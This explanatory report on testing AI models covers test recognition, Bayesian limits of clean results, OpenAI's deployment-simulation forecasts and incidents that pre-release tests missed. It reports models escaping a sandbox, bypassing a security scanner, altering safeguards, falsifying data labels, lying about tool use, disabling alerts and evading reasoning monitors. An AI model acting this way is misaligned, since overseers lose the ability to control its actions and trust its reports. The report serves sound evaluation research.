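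The success rate seems to have depended heavily on what the model thought the test was measuring. It was 46.1% overall, 61.3% in runs where the model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, and 22.8% in runs where it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant opens Vera Holt's file and finds a note saying "Do not issue refunds on this account until the fraud team has called". An assistant that treats the note as a planted instruction will ignore it and pay the refund, which is right if the note is an attack but wrong if it is a genuine warning.

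The comparison doesn't prove that a wrong guess caused the failures. Some warnings may have looked more like injected instructions than others, and those would produce both more wrong guesses and more failures, even if the guess had no effect. Telling the model what the test measures in a randomly chosen subset of cases would help separate the two explanations. Hsu and Arnesen also acknowledge that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones, so part of the gap may come from differences in the tasks.

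Despite the gap, models that scored better on the test tended to do better in production, and OpenAI concludes that the test is still useful for comparing models. This is plausible for large differences between models. But the gap varied by 27 points, so two models whose test scores differ by less than that could in principle rank in the opposite order in production. Six models are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

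### Why the bias can go in either direction

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $r_0$ when it doesn't recognise a test and at rate $r_1$ when it does, and that it recognises a share $q$ of the test runs. The measured rate is then

$$(1-q)\,r_0 + q\,r_1 = r_0 + q\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

If the test and real use don't differ in any other way, and the model doesn't mistake real use for a test, $r_0$ is the rate the tester wants and $q(r_1-r_0)$ is the bias. Suppose the shop's assistant leaks another customer's data in 10% of cases where it notices nothing unusual. If it recognises half of the test runs and treats them as tests of privacy, it might leak in only 2% of those, and the measured rate would be 6%. If it instead treats them as tests of helpfulness and leaks in 30%, the measured rate would be 20%. In the study of warnings, recognition seems to have made the result worse than it would be in real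 use. Apollo found that in some cases Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved more honestly when it had recognised the test, and couldn't rule out that this partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

The bias can also create a difference in measured rates between two versions that behave identically when they don't recognise a test. With the invented rates of 10% and 2%, an older version that recognises 20% of the runs would have a measured rate of 8.4%, and a newer one that recognises 80% would have a measured rate of 3.6%. The newer version would appear more than twice as safe because it recognises tests more often.

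Discarding the runs that mention a test doesn't reliably solve this problem. In some of the remaining runs, the model may have recognised the test without writing that down. The remaining runs may also come from a different mix of scenarios, since models tend to mention a test most often in the most extreme situations.

### What a clean result is worth

Whether a model recognises a test matters most when the tester wants to rule out deliberate deception. In July 2026, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research argued that a clean result is informative only to the extent that the assessment was likely to catch a misaligned model. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist similarly wondered whether a deceptive, misaligned model would have produced the same observations as those in the system card for Claude Opus 4. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was dangerous,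 but very little of that doubt came from evidence in the card.

Bayes' rule makes the argument exact. Let $m$ be the probability, before the assessment, that the model is misaligned. Let $d$ be the chance that the assessment would flag a misaligned model, and $f$ the chance that it would wrongly flag an aligned one. After a clean result, the probability that the model is misaligned is

$$\Pr(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{m(1-d)}{m(1-d) + (1-m)(1-f)}$$

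Suppose, for illustration, that $m$ is 5% and $f$ is 10%. Of 1,000 models, 50 are then misaligned, and the assessment passes 855 of the 950 aligned ones. If it detects 60% of misaligned models, it passes the other 20, which make up 2.3% of the 875 clean results. If it detects only 20%, it passes 40, and misaligned models make up 4.5% of clean results.

| Detection rate | Probability of misalignment after a clean result | After a flag |
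|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3% | 24% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

In the last row, the assessment flags aligned and misaligned models equally often, so neither result is informative. A good assessment can come closer to this if misaligned models recognise it. Suppose a test would catch 60% of misaligned models if they never recognised it, but a misaligned model recognises it two-thirds of the time and then behaves perfectly. The detection rate falls to $0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$, or 20%. Running more tests of the same kind would help only a little, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

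Nobody knows the detection rate for real models, which limits what the formula can show about any one of them. Testers could estimate the rate by deliberately training misaligned models and checking how many the assessment catches, though such models may be easier to catch than ones that became misaligned by accident. Because the rate is unknown, evidence that doesn't depend on a staged scenario is also useful. Anthropic supported its conclusions about Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly with pilot use, in which it saw no surprising discontinuities between testing and deployment, but a short pilot could easily miss a rare failure.

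### Whether fixed payloads escape the problem

Stored attacks are often easier to recognise as tests than realistic tasks. A blunt request for a nerve agent, wrapped in a well-known jailbreak, looks like a benchmark item. *Beam Model Technical Report* states that Beam mentioned a test about as often in its developers' safety evaluations as in deployment traffic, except on the jailbreak evaluation.

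Recognising an attack test distorts the result less if the model is responding to features that real attacks share. If the shop's assistant refuses to forward the customer list because the instruction looks like an attack or a trick, it will probably also refuse when a criminal sends the same instruction. The result is misleading when the clue appears only in the test, for example if all two hundred stored emails come from an invented company and name the same outside address. The assistant might then refuse only because of those details. Or it might obey because it concludes that the customers aren't real and nobody can be harmed, in which case the test overstates the danger.

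A tester can check for such clues with fairly little effort, for example by placing the same payloads in de-identified copies of the shop's own mail and seeing whether the success rate changes. Counting how often each version of the assistant mentions a test would also help, although a low count alone proves little.

Stored attacks are a poor way to look for scheming even if the model never recognises them. They test whether an outsider can make the assistant misbehave, and a model with hidden goals would have no reason to obey a stranger's email. Such a model could resist all two hundred attacks as reliably as an aligned one. The detection rate would then be about the same as the false-alarm rate, so the result would leave the probability of misalignment at 5%.

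## Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying real conversations

Stored attacks and written scenarios only show what a model does with inputs that a tester thought of. A developer whose older model is already in use can also test a new model on the conversations people had with the old one. Suppose the furniture shop wants to replace its assistant. It could have the new assistant answer 200,000 messages that customers sent to the old one, without sending the answers, and count how many contain another customer's data. This would estimate the rate of misbehaviour in use, called $\beta$ earlier, much more directly than an invented scenario. The messages would also contain few clues that the assistant was being tested.

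In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers at OpenAI turned this idea into a procedure called *deployment simulation* and compared its forecasts with what happened after release.

### From an old conversation to a checked forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which makes up the *prefix*, and delete everything after it.
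2. The new model writes the next response in a copy of the real product's environment.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list and freeze a grader for each one, here a fixed prompt for a language-model judge. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast came.

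In the paper's notation, $X \to Y$ means that model $X$ answers prefixes from conversations with model $Y$. The forecast $r_c(X \to Y)$ estimates $r_c(X)$, the rate of misbehaviour in category $c$ once $X$ is in use. The new model, $X$, writes only one response per prefix. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all from the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and users who hadn't allowed this use of their data.

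The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or unhealthy responses to vulnerable users, such as harassment, extremism and encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool or claiming to be working in the background. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used prefixes from GPT-5.2, and the researchers fixed these forecasts before seeing the results. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

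### A fixed set of difficult prompts

The researchers compared their forecasts with results from Challenging Prompts, a stored set of prompts from real use on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used this set for launch decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the set as deliberately difficult and warns that error rates on it do not represent those in average traffic.

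Challenging Prompts works like a fixed-payload test, because every model receives the same stored inputs and the score is the share of unsafe responses. But it isn't a set of attacks, since a prompt is included because a model failed on it, whatever the user intended. Some users may have been trying to trick the model, but others probably asked for something it should have handled better. The comparison therefore tests how well a stored set of hard cases forecasts ordinary use. It provides little evidence about whether stored attacks are a good measure of resistance to attackers.

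### Which way the rates moved

Challenging Prompts covers nine of the content categories, which gives 27 cases over three releases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall. The second and third rows are calculated from the paper's list of cases.

| Cases | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
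| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rate changed less than 1.5-fold | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The first row is the paper's headline result, but the extremism category makes simulation's advantage look larger than it should. No model failed on any extremism prompt in the fixed set, so the set predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong for all three releases. Deployment simulation got all three right, but on very little evidence. For GPT-5.1, the simulated rate rose from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000 responses, a difference of roughly one response in a simulation of about 200,000. Without extremism, simulation was right in only two more cases than the fixed set.

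The smaller changes in the third row matter less because some were close to zero. For instance, unsafe responses about self-harm fell from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

Challenging Prompts forecast poorly, often getting the direction of change wrong. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the set rose in all eight categories other than extremism, but in real use it fell in four of them. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the rate on the set fell in all eight, but in real use it rose in three. The set may mostly reflect whether a model has become more or less cautious overall, which would make it a poor guide to any particular category.

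### Forecast rates against an assumption of no change

Deployment simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. To measure error, the researchers divide the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller, so forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of two if the true rate is 10. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, gives a median error of 1.5 and says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. Over 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

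That correlation is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the outcome. On the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the outcome, and simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87.

The researchers had registered a test against exactly this assumption of no change. If the graders flag $K$ of $N$ real responses and the forecast rate is $p$, the forecast's score is its log-loss, the measure of error used earlier for HarmBench:

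$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big]$$

Deployment simulation scored better than a forecast of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if neither method had an advantage, simulation would do at least this well about two times in three. The test therefore provides no evidence that simulation forecasts better than assuming no change.

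The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours, as these figures per 100,000 responses suggest:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Fabricated facts" means presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't. The forecasts lost more ground in this one category than they trailed by overall, so simulation would have come out ahead without it. Dropping the category after seeing the result would be unfair, but a result that one category can reverse isn't strong evidence against the method.

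The researchers point out that simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in only 3 of the other 9. Much of that pattern is inevitable, because a no-change forecast necessarily does badly where the rate changed a lot and well where it hardly moved, and a developer can't know beforehand which categories will change. A better argument for simulation is that it can warn developers of an increase, which a no-change forecast never can. Lying about tools more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly.

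### How firm the advantage over the fixed set is

A second registered test compared the forecast rates with those from Challenging Prompts. To turn failures on the set into rates in use, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models:

$$\log(\text{rate in use}) = a\,\log(\text{failure rate on the set}) + b$$

Deployment simulation scored better in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. This is weak evidence, and the history of the forecasts makes it weaker. The table gives the p-values at each stage.

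| Stage | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after a pipeline update | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

GPT-5.4 was already in use when the researchers made their simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The new forecasts were blind, because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, but only the March forecasts were early enough to inform a launch decision. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. One had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and the other had made the no-change forecast for fabricated facts much too low. They corrected both, even though this made their own method look worse, and they say that the final result should not be called confirmatory.

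Three categories account for nearly all of the simulation's remaining advantage. In one of them, non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 didn't fail on any prompt in the fixed set, so the fitted line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation forecast 12.0. In another, extremism, no model had ever failed on the fixed set. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the fixed set being saturated, and a fresh set of hard prompts might have done better. For harassment, the fixed set's forecast of 47.6 was closer to the actual rate of 63.4 than the simulation's forecast of 36.5.

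### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by about 85% from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but it more than tripled.

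Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new kinds of failure. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers say their audit of a simulated deployment would have exposed it before release. But this is one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations after release found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers had calculated that, with 700,000 responses, the audit should catch anything that occurs at least three times per 100,000. That calculation assumes the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, and the paper's only supporting case is calculator hacking.

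To find out why forecasts went wrong, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own conversations. The ratio of forecast to actual rate then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right is the *prefix error*, which arises because people wrote different things to GPT-5.2 than to GPT-5.4. The second is the *environment error*, which arises because the simulation doesn't perfectly copy the product. The two errors can partly cancel. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking forecast. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, which they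 have since fixed.

Prefix errors were smaller, but they may be harder to remove. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks could explain some of this variation. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used conversations from December and January to predict behaviour between 12 and 26 March, and the researchers now think more recent conversations would have been better.

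Later uses of the method give some evidence of progress. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2. That figure includes only the environment error, so a forecast for a new model should be somewhat less accurate. The fifth step has proved hard to keep up. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5's deployment before its release, but then changed the pipeline so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the outcome.

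The two methods also gave conflicting results for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On Challenging Prompts, its failure rate for gore was 29%, up from 20% for GPT-5.5, while its rate for sexual content stayed about the same. The simulation showed no significant change in gore but a 40% increase in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. Both results could be right, because a model can get worse on hard cases that are very rare in use. The increase in sexual content is tentative, since the tests in the system card used a 10% significance level for each category without correcting for the number of tests. At that level, about one in ten unchanged categories would look significant by chance.

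### Whether a replay looks like a test

Replayed conversations should be hard for a model to recognise as tests, and the measurements largely confirm this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares real use, replays and traditional tests for GPT-5.2 on three of the measures described in the previous section:

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
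| Model calls it a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The second row covers only alignment tests, because mentions never occurred in the capability tests. The 26.8% is less typical than it looks, because it comes almost entirely from one test about sabotaging safety research. Eight of the fifteen scheming tests in that group had no mentions.

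The model seems to have classified traditional tests by obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Several of these tests, including a mathematics competition, were never meant to look like ordinary use. The table also leaves out Challenging Prompts, which comes from real conversations and would presumably be much harder for a model to recognise as a test. Lower evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to prefer replays to artificial scenarios, but probably not to Challenging Prompts.

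Models were slightly less likely in replays than in real use to wonder whether they were being tested. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggests that tool errors and other surprises prompt models to wonder about this, and that such surprises are less common in replays. If so, the lower rate is weak evidence that the simulation runs more smoothly than the real product.

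### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can take actions. If the furniture shop's new assistant tries to issue a refund during a replay, the shop has to block it, because the customer would really be paid. The shop also can't easily restore its database to how it was when the original message arrived. A coding agent has the same problem on a larger scale, since a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls.

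The researchers addressed this by having another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The simulating model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only network services. For example, if the shop's new assistant looked up Vera Holt's order just as the old one had, the simulator could return the same record. If it opened Daniel Osei's file instead, the simulator might have to make something up. The original run is therefore least useful when the new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when the developer most needs a realistic response.

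To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. Without the extra resources, the judge chose the simulated continuation in 11.6% of pairs. With all of them, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, so a different judge might notice faults that this one missed.

A more relevant check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own Codex tasks, the rates were similar to those in real use, and OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars". The simulation forecast more misbehaviour from GPT-5.5 in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare this with what happened. OpenAI later simulated GPT-6 Astra using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and it received roughly half as many flags for more serious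 misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. The OpenAI researchers had three newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when they used recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat results also correctly predicted which would do better, where guessing would give 50%.

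Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the analysis to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real one, even though the conversations long predate the model. This supports the idea that old prompts can expose a new model's own faults. But the individual forecasts are rough, since 95% fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were far larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents, which is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

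Graders of deception normally read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. When graders couldn't read it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, probably because a grader can't easily tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing them.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of these models had also been ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing models with invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults such as complying too readily. The data are consistent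 with both explanations. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so this does little to rule out favouritism.

### Failures that a replay cannot show

The clearest gap in replay testing is rare, severe failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest future versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards. Suppose 1% of the shop's messages involve merged files. The shop could draw half of its replayed messages from these and find that the assistant leaks data in 2% of them and in 0.01% of the rest. Weighting each rate by its real share of messages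 gives an overall rate of $0.01 \times 2\% + 0.99 \times 0.01\%$, or about 0.03%. Oversampling only works for risks that someone already knows how to identify.

Replay also leaves a gap in testing against determined attackers. It contains only the attacks that people tried on the old model, and it stops after one response, so nobody can adjust the attack to the new model's answer. An attack tuned to the old model may fail against its successor simply because nobody has retuned it. The shop would still need its two hundred stored emails, and probably a red team.

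Replays can also miss problems that develop over long conversations, because the earlier replies in each prefix come from the old model. If the new assistant tends to flatter customers a little more with every reply, that flattery won't build up in a replay. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked.

Finally, the method can't reveal failures that its graders miss. The same graders produce both the forecast and the later measurement, so a close match only shows that the researchers predicted the graders' verdicts. False alarms can also produce a match. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 20,000 would be far more accurate than the judges described earlier, yet it would add five flags per 100,000 responses, which is more than the rate of 4.6 per 100,000 measured for extremism in GPT-5.4. The graders for deception also depend on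 what the model writes in its reasoning. If a future model stopped writing down its intentions, the graders would miss the deception in both the forecast and the check after release, and the two would still match.

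## Failures that pre-release tests missed

Replayed conversations show how a new model handles what people asked of an old one, but they reveal much less about a model that keeps working for hours or days after the old one would have stopped. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a model, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in ways the pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, changed the model and its safeguards, and restored limited access.

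In one incident, during a test of ability rather than safety, a model found a real improvement for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had been told to post results only to OpenAI's Slack workspace, but the contest's instructions tell entrants to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it off the outside network. It searched for about an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox and published its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

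In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to obtain them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model bypassed the scanner. It told the user what it was doing and why, so a test that counts covert actions, like the one OpenAI built with Apollo Research, would probably not have counted this as a failure.

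### Why the tests missed them

OpenAI doesn't name the tests the model had passed, but it says tests designed for models that work for shorter periods can miss such behaviour. Even if the model's inclinations never change, a longer run is more likely to include a failure because each step is another chance to fail. The earlier formula for repeated attempts therefore applies. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something unauthorised at each step, a test of 20 steps has a 0.2% chance of showing the failure, while a run of 5,000 steps has a 39% chance.

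This calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, so it doesn't account for persistence. According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox, while the new model often kept trying. In the NanoGPT incident, a thirty-minute test would have ended before the model got out of the sandbox, and the tester might have recorded a safe run.

Testers can reduce this problem by scoring attempts as well as successes. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, the AI commentator thezvi argues that if a model looked for a weakness and failed to find one, this should not reassure us, because a more capable successor may find it. There is some doubt about whether the earlier models looked, because OpenAI says both that they stopped at such limits and that they "did not manage to find vulnerabilities".

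OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. A short test can't show this, because the instruction is still recent when the test ends. Training the model to remember instructions helped it stay aligned for longer, but thezvi doubts that forgetting was the main problem. The incidents support that doubt. Forgetting might explain why the model submitted its result to GitHub instead of Slack, but not why it spent an hour getting past a barrier that was blocking it at the time.

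A series of acceptable steps can also have an unacceptable result. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant exports the delivery addresses to a spreadsheet, puts it in a folder shared with the courier, and later opens that folder to anyone with the link because a new driver can't log in. The shop allows each action, so a judge that reviews them one at a time would approve all three, even though together they make the customer list public. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it.

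### Tests built from the incidents

OpenAI says that better results on the tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production, but it gives no figures. To support the claim, it would need to compare the rate of misbehaviour before and after the improvement while keeping the monitoring and the work the same. The company changed the tests, training, monitoring and users' controls before it restored access, so even a large fall in incidents wouldn't show which change was responsible.

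OpenAI reports replaying a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This result is evidence about the safeguards, not the tests. The severity ratings seem to depend partly on luck. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it took effect.

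thezvi objects that the company mostly learned to catch the attempts and did much less to remove the model's inclination to make them. That is a little unfair to the extra training, but the published evidence does concern catching. thezvi also points out that OpenAI doesn't explain why its earlier system caught the behaviour only after the fact. That gap affects the new tests too, because a developer can build them only from incidents that somebody noticed. If the monitors miss a kind of failure, no test for it will follow.

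A test built from one incident can also be too narrow to catch a similar failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while working on very hard cybersecurity problems. OpenAI then built a test that puts an easier, forbidden target next to problems of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on environments made for this test, so the improvement probably didn't come from practice alone.

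UK AISI based a different test on incidents in which models had attacked real open-source software. In a simulated cybersecurity task, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. Even so, the first test alone would have given a developer no sign of the problem.

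Pre-release checks can still stop a model with this kind of fault. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### How much a clean result rules out

After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the failure rate $p$ is at most $1-0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence, as in the earlier discussion of Kaur's argument. Since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, the term $0.05^{1/n}$ is close to $1-3/n$ when $n$ is large, so the upper bound simplifies to

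$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If the furniture shop's assistant writes 2,000 replies a day, it could leak six times a day. To rule out a failure rate of 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000, the shop would need about 100,000 clean runs.

Apollo Research's tests of Astra, which OpenAI includes in the system card, show how easily a small test can miss a rare failure. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo ran GPT-5.6 Sol only 100 times, which was enough to detect the failure because that model falsified labels in 36 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, there would have been an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the rule above, its rate with the explanation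 is at most about 0.015%, less than a tenth of its rate without it.

The $3/n$ rule holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose the shop's tester runs each of 20 scenarios 50 times and sees no failures. That makes 1,000 runs, but if a scenario either causes a leak every time or never does, the tester has made only 20 observations, and up to about 14% of such scenarios could still cause leaks. Agents that communicate can also break independence. Models in training at OpenAI used an internal software store to leave notes that other runs could read, according to *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax. The company acknowledges that this can undermine the assumption that examples are independent in both training and evaluation.

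A judge that misses failures weakens the bound as well. If it catches a share $t$ of them and flags nothing in $n$ runs, the upper bound rises to

$$p \approx \frac{3}{t\,n}$$

With a judge that catches 60% of failures, 1,000 apparently clean runs leave room for 5 in 1,000 instead of 3.

Rare failures can appear in realistic work even when a model has a nearly perfect record on fixed tests. In OpenAI's tests of workplace tasks, Astra's rate of circumventing restrictions was 0.0%. In the simulation of internal Codex tasks mentioned earlier, monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour 34 times, or in 0.063% of tasks. At that rate, a test of 1,000 tasks would have a 53% chance of showing no serious failures. In one flagged case, Astra altered a safeguard that was blocking the deployment of an urgent change the user wanted.

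### What live use can't show

The shop's customers would supply 100,000 real trials in fifty days, but the mix of work keeps changing, so the leak rate in live use can change even when the assistant doesn't. Suppose the assistant leaks data in 1% of refund disputes and never in other work. If refund disputes rise from 2% to 10% of its messages after Christmas, its overall leak rate rises from 0.02% to 0.1%.

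Monitors also miss failures. In *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, OpenAI warns that its monitoring system can overlook problems and flag legitimate activity. OpenAI also says that an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, because the monitor works alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance. An agent can also interfere with the monitoring by mistake. OpenAI describes an agent whose user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and disabled security alerts.

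Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning may also become less effective from one model to the next. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. If the monitors flag Astra less often than Sol, that is therefore weaker evidence of better behaviour than it would be if both models' reasoning were equally revealing. These findings don't show that Astra hides things in ordinary use.

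Even failures that are eventually detected can go unnoticed for weeks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presented six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Mediafax gives dates for two of the incidents, which OpenAI discovered 22 and 10 days after they happened. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that the reports are individual instances and don't reflect how often misalignment occurs.

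Safeguards also hide what an assistant would have done after a mistake. If the shop's software stops the assistant from emailing a spreadsheet of customers, the shop learns that the assistant tried, but not whether it would have recalled the message or sent ten more. The shop could find out by switching the safeguard off, but that would put its customers at risk.

Starting with employees limits that risk, but employees aren't typical users. OpenAI's researchers give models long technical tasks and substantial access to computing power and internal systems, which may produce failures that would never occur at a furniture shop. They are also unlikely to ask about a missing sofa or argue about a refund. OpenAI therefore treats its simulation of internal coding work mainly as evidence about internal use.

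### Auditor agents

OpenAI uses the auditor agents described earlier to search for failures that are too rare to wait for or too dangerous to risk in real use. The agents keep reworking a task in response to what the model does, and OpenAI gives them considerable computing power. OpenAI reports that, besides misusing credentials and fabricating records, models removed checks that blocked their progress and tried to leave a sandbox to recover lost data. Once the auditors elicit a failure, OpenAI can also test whether its safeguards would detect and contain the behaviour.

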